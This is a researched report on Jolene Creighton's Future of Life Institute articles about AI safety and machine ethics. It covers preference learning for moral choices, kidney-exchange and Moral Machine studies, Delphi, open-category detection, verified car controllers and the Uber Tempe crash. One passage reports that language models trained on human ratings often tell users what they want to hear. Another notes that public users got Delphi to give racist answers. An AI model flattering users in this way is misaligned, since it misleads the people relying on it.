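# Jolene Creighton's explainers on AI value alignment and machine ethics

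## The articles and how they came to be written

Jolene Creighton, an American science journalist and editor, wrote a handful of articles between 2016 and 2019 that explain research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers. They appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has also funded such research. Most describe one researcher's work on one problem, such as how to prove that a self-driving car's controller is safe, or how a program might learn moral judgment from people's choices.

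Much of this research bears on value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and actions fit what people want and value. Tucker Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of YouTube, whose software picks the next video to keep people watching. Zeynep Tufekci, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, watched videos of Trump rallies to learn about his appeal to voters, and soon found white nationalist propaganda and Holocaust denial in her autoplay queue. The software was doing well at the goal its designers had given it, but that goal was a poor substitute for what a viewer would choose on reflection.

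Machine ethics is the study of how machines could make moral judgments and act on them. The Future of Life Institute's *The Evolution of AI* (2016) opens with the usual example, in which a child on a bicycle swerves in front of a self-driving car. The car can carry on and hit the child, cross into the oncoming lane and hit another car, or leave the road and hit a tree. Any of these may kill someone. Better brakes would make such choices rarer, but someone still has to decide what the software should do, and people disagree about that.

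Scholars define the field more broadly. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) cites a 2007 definition by Anderson and Anderson that covers the consequences of machine behaviour for human users and other machines. In that paper, the central question is what would make an artificial entity a moral agent, able to do wrong and perhaps to bear responsibility for it, or a moral patient, which others can wrong. Creighton's articles address the practical question of what to build, not this one.

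### A science editor and a think tank

Before writing about AI, Creighton studied English, taught writing and communication at the University of Southern Mississippi, and co-founded a popular science site, From Quarks to Quasars, in 2012. The technology news site Futurism acquired it in 2015, and Creighton became Futurism's founding editor-in-chief. Accounts differ on who co-founded Futurism. Interesting Engineering, another technology site, called Creighton a co-founder when it announced her as its new editor-in-chief in December 2020, but other accounts name Alex Klokus and Jordan Lejuwaan.

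The same announcement lists FLI after NBC, Business Insider and ScienceAlert among the outlets that had published her, which probably reflects how small a part AI safety plays in her career. Creighton now describes herself on her website as a media and marketing executive. She still runs From Quarks to Quasars, consults for science and technology companies, and leads communications for the National Speleological Society, an organisation for cavers.

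Unlike a news site, FLI publishes articles to serve a cause, which it describes as steering powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. That is no reason to disbelieve the articles, but it is some reason to notice whom they quote. FLI dates from 2014, and *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* puts its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May of that year. In January 2015 it held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, whose guests included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

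In the *FLI July 2016 Newsletter* (2016), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced that Futurism's writers would interview AI safety researchers as the two partners' first joint project. The article about the car and the child dates from that month and covers the work of Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University who held an FLI grant.

Creighton also continued to write about AI safety for Futurism. Her March 2018 article, *OpenAI Wants to Make Safe AI*, reports a conversation in Dubai with Michael Page, then policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Page was candid about how little anyone knew, and when asked what his job meant in practice, he told her he was still trying to work that out. In the article, Creighton counts AI among the greatest threats humanity will face, and she names FLI first among the groups working to meet it. She already shared much of FLI's outlook four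 months before the first of her signed AI articles appeared on its site.

### The signed articles

Creighton has the byline on five FLI articles about AI. In 2018 she published *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, *Governing AI* and *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*. In March 2019 she published *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* and *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, two halves of one interview. Several of the articles discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a broad range of problems, including ones its designers did not plan for.

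| Article | Researcher | Subject | Mentions FLI's grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creighton, 27 July 2018 | Bart Selman, Cornell University | Whether machine reasoning will reach the human level, and how fast it might go on from there | Yes |
| Creighton, 30 August 2018 | Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe, Governance of AI Program (GovAI) | How governments and companies might steer the development of advanced AI | Yes |
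| Creighton, 13 December 2018 | André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon University | Mathematical proof that cars, aircraft and other machines under computer control move safely | No |
| Creighton, 19 March 2019 | Ramana Kumar, DeepMind | AI systems that redesign themselves, and why it is hard to check the result in advance | No |
| Creighton, 21 March 2019 | Ramana Kumar, DeepMind | The limits on using a system's own reasoning to show that its successors will reason safely | No |

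The governance article differs from the other four. Creighton put questions to Leung, but took Dafoe's remarks from a podcast he had recorded with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The article describes a research programme that had few results yet, while the others explain technical ideas. Leung told Creighton that her team did not have policy recommendations robust enough to offer for the near term. FLI later changed the article's title, adding a note that the piece "is not about regulating AI".

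Neither "value alignment" nor "machine ethics" occurs in any of the five. Values come up in passing: GovAI asks, among other questions, which values to build into a system of governance, and Kumar remarks that "safe" has a meaning only relative to the values of the people an AI system serves. Creighton approaches the subject indirectly, through reasoning, proof and government. In the two Kumar articles, the reason is his view that engineers can work on making a system reliable while others argue about what it ought to do. The 2016 article, which also uses neither phrase, comes closest to the subject, because Conitzer's project was an attempt to get moral judgments into a machine directly.

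Creighton wrote for FLI as a generalist on major dangers, including AI and nuclear weapons. *FLI October, 2018 Newsletter* (Revathi Kumar, 2018) lists her article on President Trump's plan to withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which dated from the Reagan and Gorbachev years. In February 2019 she wrote about the treaty's collapse.

### Two articles without a name

It is reasonable to treat the 2016 article as Creighton's, although the byline on Futurism's original page is unconfirmed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited its own copy, dated 6 July 2016, to "a guest blogger" and noted that the text first appeared on Futurism. But FLI's newsletter for that month listed the article among its most popular, with "By Jolene Creighton" under the title. The newsletter is good evidence because FLI had just set up the partnership that produced the article and was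 in a position to know who wrote it, and nothing points to anyone else.

At least one other person worked on the article, however, which matters when judging Creighton's style from it. In September 2016 Revathi Kumar reprinted it, again without a byline and with small corrections, on a profile page titled *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar 2016). The July version gives the name of a game as "Alpha Go", which the September version changes to Go, the game that the program AlphaGo plays. The September version also omits the closing line, which welcomed readers to "the dawn of moral robots".

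The evidence does not show who wrote the interview with Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, about how an AI system can notice that it has met something unfamiliar. The interview appears on a profile page, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Revathi Kumar, 2016), and Kumar's is the only name at the head of the page. The page is dated 30 September 2016, but the interview mentions a paper that Dietterich's team presented at a machine learning conference in 2018. Someone therefore finished the interview in or after 2018, the year Creighton's signed interviews began to appear.

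The Dietterich interview also reads like Creighton's writing. In it, the researcher "turns to self-driving cars" to explain a point, and in the interview that Creighton signed in December 2018, Platzer "turns to self-driving vehicles" to do the same. The similarity is only suggestive, because FLI had other writers working to a similar plan and a shared editor could account for shared phrases. This report therefore leaves the Dietterich interview unattributed.

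Davey, not Creighton, wrote the article with "value alignment" in its title, in October 2018, from an interview with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute. Evans worries that behaviour is a poor guide to values. People want healthy food when relaxed and greasy food when stressed, and a machine that learns from watching them has to work out which they really value. None of Creighton's five signed articles discusses this problem.

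### Who paid for the research

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grant series consisted of articles for general readers on the AI safety research that FLI's grants supported. The money for the grants came from Musk and from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. FLI's pages give the sum it recommended for two of the projects. FLI's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* lists $200,000 for Conitzer's project, which combined computer science, philosophy and psychology. Revathi Kumar gives the same figure for Dietterich's project on detecting the unfamiliar. None of Creighton's five signed articles states the size of a grant.

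The articles vary in how much they disclose about funding. The 2016 article discloses the most, mentioning Conitzer's FLI grant near the top, in the sentence that introduces him, and naming the donors at the end. The Selman and governance articles, Davey's article and the Dietterich interview all close with the same line about the grant series and its donors. Platzer's interview and both parts of Ramana Kumar's contain no funding disclosure. The second Kumar article describes a specific project, an attempt to build a small working model of a self-modifying agent inside a program that checks proofs, but readers cannot tell from the article whether FLI paid for that work.

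FLI's funding of the research it covers matters less for the accuracy of the explanations than for the choice of what to explain. An institute that writes about research it funds will mostly present people who share its view of what the problems are, and is unlikely to feature researchers who think those problems are remote or badly posed. Readers can allow for this when an article includes the closing line.

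### How an article runs

Creighton usually begins with technology the reader already uses, then turns to a danger. The Selman interview opens with Uber's computer vision and Netflix's recommendations, the Platzer interview with a medical app in north London, electronic payments and GPS, and the first Kumar interview with AlphaGo. The turn is abrupt in the Platzer interview, which moves within a few lines from the benefits of GPS to technologies that could pose "existential challenges", although Platzer works on keeping cars and aircraft from doing harm. The Selman article moves from machines that reason better than people to a threat to humanity in one sentence, without giving an argument.

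The articles then introduce the researcher, and improve from there. Creighton defines the main term, gives an everyday example and quotes the researcher. To show what Selman means by reasoning, she describes a person in a soccer outfit riding a bicycle down a city street. Human onlookers infer that this is a soccer player, though there is no ball or field. Creighton writes that AI in 2018 probably could not, because it had learned to recognise patterns and this case required combining what it saw with background knowledge. The example is easy to follow and draws a real distinction between recognising patterns and reasoning. Most of the articles end with the next stage of the work or a forecast.

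Creighton reuses some of her explanations within the series. The Platzer interview and the second Kumar interview both use the idea of a correctness proof, a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, always meets its specification (the statement of how it is supposed to behave). Her March 2019 explanation repeats the one from December 2018 almost word for word, including a phrase about "control algorithms". The phrase suits Platzer's cars but fits Kumar's problem rather badly, since he is concerned with an agent that may replace its own algorithms with others nobody has seen.

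Another drawback of the plan is that hardly anyone from outside a project comments on it. Creighton does cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the start of the Selman article, on his view that true reasoning lies several steps beyond pattern recognition, and the economist Marshall Burke in the first Kumar article, on his prediction that AGI could help against hunger and poverty, but neither assesses the research that follows. When Platzer tells Creighton that his proof software is a "gigantic, quantum leap" and more rigorous than anything else in its field, she prints the claim without a second opinion.

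## Teaching a machine morality from human choices

The 2016 article on Vincent Conitzer's project, most probably by Creighton, moves in a few lines from the example of the car and the child on the bicycle to the conclusion that computers need a moral code. It argues that human drivers face such dilemmas, so a self-driving car must be able to choose too. The conclusion goes further than the example supports. A car needs some rule for emergencies, but that rule could be "brake hard and stay in lane", which few people would call a moral code.

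Conitzer told the interviewer that software already makes decisions that weigh one person's interests against another's, and that researchers can make progress on such trade-offs without a superintelligent machine. In the Future of Life Institute copy of the article, he says his team first asks people what they would do in a given situation, then uses machine learning to look for the general pattern in their answers. A program that predicted people's decisions well enough could make the decisions itself.

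Conitzer cautioned that a machine trained this way could get stuck at the moral level of the people it learned from. The same survey a hundred years ago would have produced much more racist and sexist answers, and people a hundred years from now may find the present treatment of animals immoral. He also saw a limit in game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. He said it can easily represent pure altruism but cannot account for the idea that one person owes another something for past behaviour. The article hardly explains this and garbles the key term, "solution concept", a rule for what counts as playing a game sensibly. Changing that rule was one of the project's main lines of work.

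### Two routes to a moral machine

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) uses the trust game to explain the problem. An experimenter gives one player $100. She may hand back any part of it, which the experimenter triples and passes to a second player. He may then return as much of that money to her as he likes. If she hands back $50, he gets $150, and if he then returns $75, she finishes with $125. If both players cared only about money, he would keep everything, and she, foreseeing this, would hand back nothing. People generally give in both roles, probably in part because they feel it is wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them.

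The second player is indebted to the first because she trusted him. Giving him a general concern for her welfare does not capture this, since he would then care about her equally whether or not she had trusted him. The remedy, which Conitzer began developing with other co-authors in 2008, is to solve the game, adjust the players' preferences based on the solution, and solve it again. After the adjustment, the second player wants the first to get back at least what she gave. In 2017 the method covered only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened.

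Some moral distinctions do not show up in a game. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it, in which case it will kill a different person. The two options are symmetrical in the game, but many people think it is worse to divert the train than to leave it alone. Conitzer and colleagues suggest labelling one option at each decision as the passive one.

The article describes only the other route, machine learning. Researchers write down each dilemma as a list of features, ask people which action is right, and train a program on the answers. For a car, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For a kidney transplant, they might include how urgently a patient needs the organ and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. Someone had to write these lists by hand, because in 2017 the team did not think a program could work from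 a description in ordinary language. Revathi Kumar reports modest early results, with the team's best program predicting people's moral ratings on a five-point scale 55% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low bar, since always guessing the most common rating would probably beat 20% as well.

### Turning choices into scores

Preference learning means fitting a model to people's choices so that it predicts what they would choose in new cases. The Duke group's main tool for this was the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a score, u, and connects the scores to choices like this:

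P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

The left side is the probability that someone offered A and B picks A, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3.

A computer fits the model by searching for the scores that make people's choices most probable. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) give an example with three patients and 100 answers for each pair. People chose patient a over b 63 times and over c 72 times, and chose b over c 58 times. The fitted scores predict 64, 71 and 59. They cannot match all three figures exactly because the model has to place the patients on a single scale. For patients nobody has compared, researchers can calculate a score from features, such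 as by adding points for each year of life gained and subtracting points for each daily drink, and estimate from the data how many points each feature is worth.

Suppose that 55% of people prefer A to B. The gap between their scores is about 0.2, and the model describes the disagreement correctly. But if the machine always picks the option with the higher score, it will pick A in all of 1,000 such cases, and the 45% who prefer B will never get their way. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case would lead to B about 450 times, but it would treat identical cases differently, and the data can't show which rule is fairer.

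Pooled data also don't show whether the 55% comes from 55 people in every hundred who always choose A and 45 who always choose B, or from a hundred people who can each barely decide. This matters because overruling a settled minority is more serious than deciding for people who are nearly undecided.

### Kidneys, crashes and everyday conduct

The Duke group's main test case was kidney exchange. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another such patient. In several countries, algorithms work out the swaps because there are too many combinations for people to search. Sometimes two plans allow the same number of transplants, so there has to be a way to choose between them.

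Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people recruited online which facts about a patient should count. They mentioned age most often, 80 times, though the instructions had given it as an example. Another 289 people then chose between patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). These differences make eight kinds of patient, and every participant judged all 28 possible pairs. They chose the young, healthy, light-drinking patient in 94% of the pairs that included that patient, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with skin cancer in remission in 6.4% of the pairs that included that one.

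The program first found the largest possible number of transplants and used the scores only to break ties. The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. The program matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores, but with them the most favoured patients found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Evenly spaced scores in the same order produced nearly the same matches, so a 55% preference for one kind of patient over another would have counted for about as much as a 95% one. Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and advise against using the scores on real patients.

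The Moral Machine was a far larger project, a website where visitors decided how a driverless car should crash. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Each scenario offered two outcomes, and the scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex and social status. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

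Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that includes Japan and Indonesia, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in a Southern cluster centred on Latin America. The visitors had selected themselves, and the millions of answers do not correct for that bias. Even with a perfect sample, policymakers would have to choose between the public's preferences and rules such as those a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues do not say that policymakers should follow the public, but they say that those who give children no special status will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child.

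*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that learned from 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations in ordinary English instead of the hand-made lists of features. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It matched crowdworkers' judgments on new examples 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on judgments from the same collection. The older GPT-3 went from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, so part of the gap probably came from learning how answers in this collection are worded.

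Delphi's mistakes are more informative than its score. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to the public website soon got it to give racist and pro-genocidal answers, and that a disclaimer was added within days. Jiang and colleagues later tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, but with 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. It also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans.

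### Whether the choices hold still

All of this assumes that people's preferences are stable enough to learn. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to decide which of two patients should get a kidney, 60 times a session for up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants almost never changed their answers on the three pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but they departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on the three contested pairs.

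Carelessness does not seem to be the reason. Participants had to confirm every choice and reversed fewer than 2% of them. On the contested pairs, they took longer to give answers that broke their own pattern. They wavered most when the model gave the two patients similar scores, as the formula predicts for a single person making a close decision.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models trained on one person's choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. These figures may understate the problem, because 1,410 people started the study, and those who passed the attention checks and came back at least twice were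 probably more careful than the rest.

Some participants shifted in a definite direction and relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a machine should learn from their earlier answers, or they may have been making up their minds, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

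In a smaller study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of decision. Ten of them treated features in ways that a simple sum of points doesn't capture, such as counting a factor only above some threshold. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. The sample is too small for reliable percentages, but the interviews suggest that some of the inconsistency comes from people still working out what they think.

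### Predicting a judgment and being right

Even if people's moral judgments were consistent and a model predicted them perfectly, it would show only what people judge to be right. Similarly, a program that predicted every pupil's answers on an arithmetic test would reproduce the wrong answers too. Conitzer told the interviewer that a program good at predicting moral decisions could go on to make them, but he did not address the difference between what people judge to be right and what is right.

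*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared a model's judgments with a reference answer, and only ten asked whether a judgment was reasonable. *Beyond Verdicts* objects to scoring models against a reference answer because reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer.

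One reply is to learn from better judgments than the ones people happen to give. In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls proposed looking for the pattern in many people's judgments of particular cases, which is roughly what Delphi does. He later added that people must also use principles of justice to correct these judgments, a method now called reflective equilibrium. Freedman and colleagues applied a simple version when they kept race out of their patient descriptions. Jiang and colleagues collected extra judgments on questions that Delphi had got wrong, many of them about social justice, and cut its disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. However, they had chosen to learn from examples partly to keep their own values out of the system, and deciding which answers to correct brings some of those values back in.

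Another reply, from Conitzer and colleagues in 2017, was to let models of many different people vote so that individual mistakes cancel out. This works as long as the mistakes are independent. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of judging correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if a shared prejudice lowers everyone's chance to 40%, that figure falls to about 2%. Conitzer's own example, the racism of a century ago, was a shared mistake, and voting would have made it look more certain.

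The remaining option is to correct the machine over time. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher on the Duke team, accepts in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?* that a machine built today would probably differ morally from one built in a hundred years. He proposes using the best views available and admitting that some may be wrong. This is sensible, and people do the same. But someone must still be able to change the machine, and to tell whether people's views have improved or merely shifted. In the kidney studies, that was hard to tell even over two weeks.

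The objection therefore holds against treating the learned pattern as moral truth, but it is much weaker when the machine only breaks ties between acceptable options. If two plans save the same number of patients, the software still has to select one, and a rule based on what the public thinks relevant is easier to defend than an arbitrary selection. Public support can give a decision some legitimacy without making it correct, which is enough for the kidney work.

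### The crash as an introduction

The child in the road was already a stock example when the article appeared. The World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016) had used it three months earlier. Writers like it because everyone understands it, it needs no speculation about superintelligence, and it shows that whoever writes the software is making a moral choice in advance.

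Crash dilemmas give a misleading picture of the field. Awad and colleagues say it is extremely hard to estimate how often they occur, but argue that society should agree on the rules beforehand however rare the cases are. That is fair, but it does not make the cases typical. In a crash dilemma, the options are few, the outcomes are certain and someone has already picked out the facts that matter. Snoswell and colleagues found that 54% of the papers in their survey used artificial dilemmas, and that only one required a model to identify the moral issue in a raw stream of information.

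Cars spread risk all the time, even when there is no dilemma, for example by how closely they follow the vehicle in front. Conitzer's team asked people about this decision, and according to Kumar most preferred to leave it to a computer. Kidney exchange would have been a better main example for the article because the decisions recur, algorithms already make them, and there is time to argue about the rules. But the team's kidney surveys began only that autumn, so it is understandable that the writer left them out.

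### How developers specify values now

By 2019 Conitzer was presenting the work as a general problem. In the abstract of his talk *Moral Artificial Intelligence* (University of Chicago, 2019), he warned that simplistic objectives often have unintended side effects once a system leaves the laboratory, and proposed that systems learn their objectives from people. Developers of language models now do this on a large scale. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, usually with the formula given above, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

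These methods are useful, but *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes the alignment they produce as fragile and shallow. Systems often tell users what they want to hear, a predictable effect of rewarding answers that people like. Voudouris and colleagues also doubt that there is a fixed set of values to learn, because values vary between people and cultures and change over time.

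Developers also write down what they want. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In the original version of the method, the model revises its own answers using written principles, and a model then does much of the work of comparing answers that people would otherwise do. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Such documents supply principles from above, as Rawls's later method requires. Both companies have revised theirs, which partly addresses Conitzer's worry about getting stuck, though the companies decide what the documents include.

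The article got much of this right. It described collecting people's choices, learning the pattern in them and using the predictions in place of human judgment, which is a fair outline of training on human comparisons. Few general readers would have met the idea in 2016. The article gave no hint that developers would also instruct their systems in prose, and Conitzer's own team did not expect programs to cope with ordinary language so soon. It also did not discuss whose choices to collect. Raters who compare chatbot answers mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, accurate or harmful, following the developer's guidelines.

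## Making machines safe without first settling ethics

Learning values from people's choices is difficult because people disagree. In Creighton's second interview with Ramana Kumar, the DeepMind researcher suggests that engineers can still make progress by treating safety separately from ethics. In the article's sense, an agent is safe if it consistently brings about the outcome its designers want, whatever that outcome is. Whether the designers should want that outcome is an ethical question that engineers can leave to others.

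Engineers don't need a view on who should have access to a building to ensure that its lift never moves with the doors open. Kumar cautiously makes the same claim about AI agents, including ones that grow more capable over time. He says the technical problem is "largely independent" of what "safe" means, because a large part of it is getting an agent to do anything reliably at all.

Thomas Dietterich, the Oregon State computer scientist, goes further in the unsigned interview on Revathi Kumar's profile page. He thinks people often apply the label "ethical decision making" to problems that are just very complicated. What a car should do depends on the road, the people nearby and the other automated systems around it. He sees the challenge as describing correctly how the system should behave, and then making sure that it does.

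### Noticing the unfamiliar

Dietterich's own project deals with the open category problem, a classifier's tendency to assign an unfamiliar object to one of the categories it was trained on. More training data of the same kind does not help. His team found that as the data grew, one standard method came to assign new kinds of objects to its existing categories with very high confidence. They saw a similar effect when they tested a neural network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles on characters from the computer game NetHack.

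His remedy is a program that gives each object an anomaly score, which measures how much it differs from familiar objects. If the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alarm and takes a safe action that its designers chose in advance, such as slowing down and pulling over. Setting the threshold is hard because nobody can collect labelled examples of every unfamiliar object a car might encounter.

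Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, a paper that Dietterich co-wrote and FLI helped to fund, get around this with two samples. One contains only familiar objects. The other is an unlabelled mixture of familiar objects and "aliens", such as a car might record on ordinary roads. The researchers also need an estimate of α, the share of aliens in the mixture. If F(x) is the share of a group that scores x or less, then:

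F_aliens(x) = (F_mixture(x) − (1 − α) × F_familiar(x)) / α

Suppose the mixture has 10,000 objects and 10% of them are aliens. If 80% of the familiar sample scores below a certain threshold, about 7,200 of the 9,000 familiar objects in the mixture should too. If 7,210 objects in the mixture actually score below it, the extra ten must be aliens. The threshold therefore misses ten of the 1,000 aliens, or 1%, and the researchers can work this out without identifying any of them. The program picks the highest threshold that keeps the estimated misses within the target, since a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

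The estimate depends on a small difference between two large counts, so it takes a lot of data. Suppose the researchers want to be 95% sure of catching 95% of aliens, and set the program to aim for 99% to leave room for error. The paper's formula then requires about 490,000 objects in each sample if aliens make up 10% of the mixture, and about 54 million if they make up 1%. Liu and colleagues say the formula is too pessimistic. On five of their eight real datasets, they came close to catching 95% with samples of about 1,500 to 14,000 objects.

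False alarms are the bigger practical problem. In the example, the threshold flags 20% of familiar objects, so there are 1,800 false alarms and 990 real ones. On most roads, aliens would make up much less than 10% of objects. If they were one in a thousand, the same threshold would produce about ten real alarms and 2,000 false ones for every 10,000 objects. A car that pulled over for every alarm would be useless, and perhaps dangerous to the traffic behind it.

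The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms. In the paper's tests, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets, and it was generally higher on images. The guarantee still holds if the researchers overestimate the share of aliens, but overestimating it by a percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. The interview calls the method a "theoretical guarantee of safety" and does not mention false alarms. The paper's main example is a survey of freshwater insects, where a false alarm only wastes a scientist's time.

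The guarantee also assumes that future aliens will come in the same kinds and proportions as those in the mixture. Liu and colleagues say the guarantee therefore makes no sense against an adversary, who could design an object to look familiar.

A system that correctly detects something unfamiliar still needs a safe way to respond. Dietterich points out that a car should not just stop when the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow, because the road may be icy and the driver behind may not be able to brake in time. He generally advises taking energy out of the system, which usually means slowing down.

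### Proving that a car will stop

André Platzer works on the other half of the problem, making sure that a system does what its specification requires. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), he writes a typical safety claim as P → [α]Q, where α describes the whole system, including both the computer's decisions and the machine's physical motion. The claim means that if P is true at the start, Q will be true after every possible run of α.

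One of Platzer's examples is the seemingly obvious claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The claim is false if someone throws the ball upwards, so the proof works only when P includes the assumptions that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls it down and that bouncing does not add speed. Much of the value of a proof is that it forces people to write down such assumptions.

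Platzer's team wrote a program, KeYmaera X, that helps engineers construct these proofs and checks every step. He told Creighton that in the previous version, the verdict on a proof depended on about 66,000 lines of code, and a mistake in any of them could have made the verdict wrong. KeYmaera X is about as large, but only 2,000 lines determine whether a proof is valid. Programmers can experiment with the rest, which searches for proofs, because the small core will reject an invalid one.

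The smaller core is a real improvement. According to *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022), many of the techniques KeYmaera X uses had unsound predecessors, which could "prove" false statements. Researchers have used KeYmaera X to verify controllers for ground robots and railways, and next-generation collision avoidance for aircraft. But the smaller core only makes a proof more likely to be correct, and a correct proof can still rest on an inaccurate model of the road.

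Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, so it needs 400/10 = 40 metres. If the controller always starts braking at least 40 metres before a stationary obstacle, one can prove that the car never hits it. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 100 metres. If it started braking 40 metres away, it would hit the obstacle at more than 15 m/s. The proof would still be correct, but it applies only when the car can brake at 5 m/s².

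Platzer's answer, which Creighton's article leaves out, is a monitor that compares the car's actual motion with the model as it drives. KeYmaera X can generate the monitor along with the proof, and Platzer and a colleague had published the method in 2016. After one second of braking on the ice, the monitor would detect that the car was doing 18 m/s instead of 15 and could switch to a fallback. By then, though, the car would have 21 metres left and need 81 to stop. The designers therefore still have to leave enough margin for the car to respond once the monitor detects a wrong assumption. They could assume ice everywhere and start braking 100 metres from every obstacle, which would be safe but would make the car nearly unusable in a city.

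The monitor also lets engineers use machine learning without proving anything about the neural network. The network proposes an action, and the monitor blocks it if it falls outside what the proof covers. This is probably the most practical part of Platzer's work for AI. But the car must correctly detect where obstacles are and how they are moving, which Uber's software failed to do.

### The crash in Tempe

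Creighton uses Uber's self-driving cars to show that research can advance while the ethical debate goes on. The cars were already on the streets, although nobody had agreed whether such cars should protect their driver or pedestrians. Her article, published on 21 March 2019, does not mention that one of Uber's cars had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, or that Uber then stopped testing on public roads until December 2018.

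The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night where there was no crosswalk. Over the next few seconds, the software changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted either that she was standing still or that she was travelling along the next lane.

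The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car could not avoid her within Uber's braking limits. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard just to soften a collision, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Two other safeguards failed. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In a simulation that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's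 system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's software clearly failed to recognize Herzberg, but Dietterich's detector would have solved only part of the problem, because an alarm also needs a safe action to go with it. The software already had a category for unknown objects, "other", and put Herzberg in it several times, but this triggered neither an alarm nor a safe action. The software assumed that unknown objects were stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

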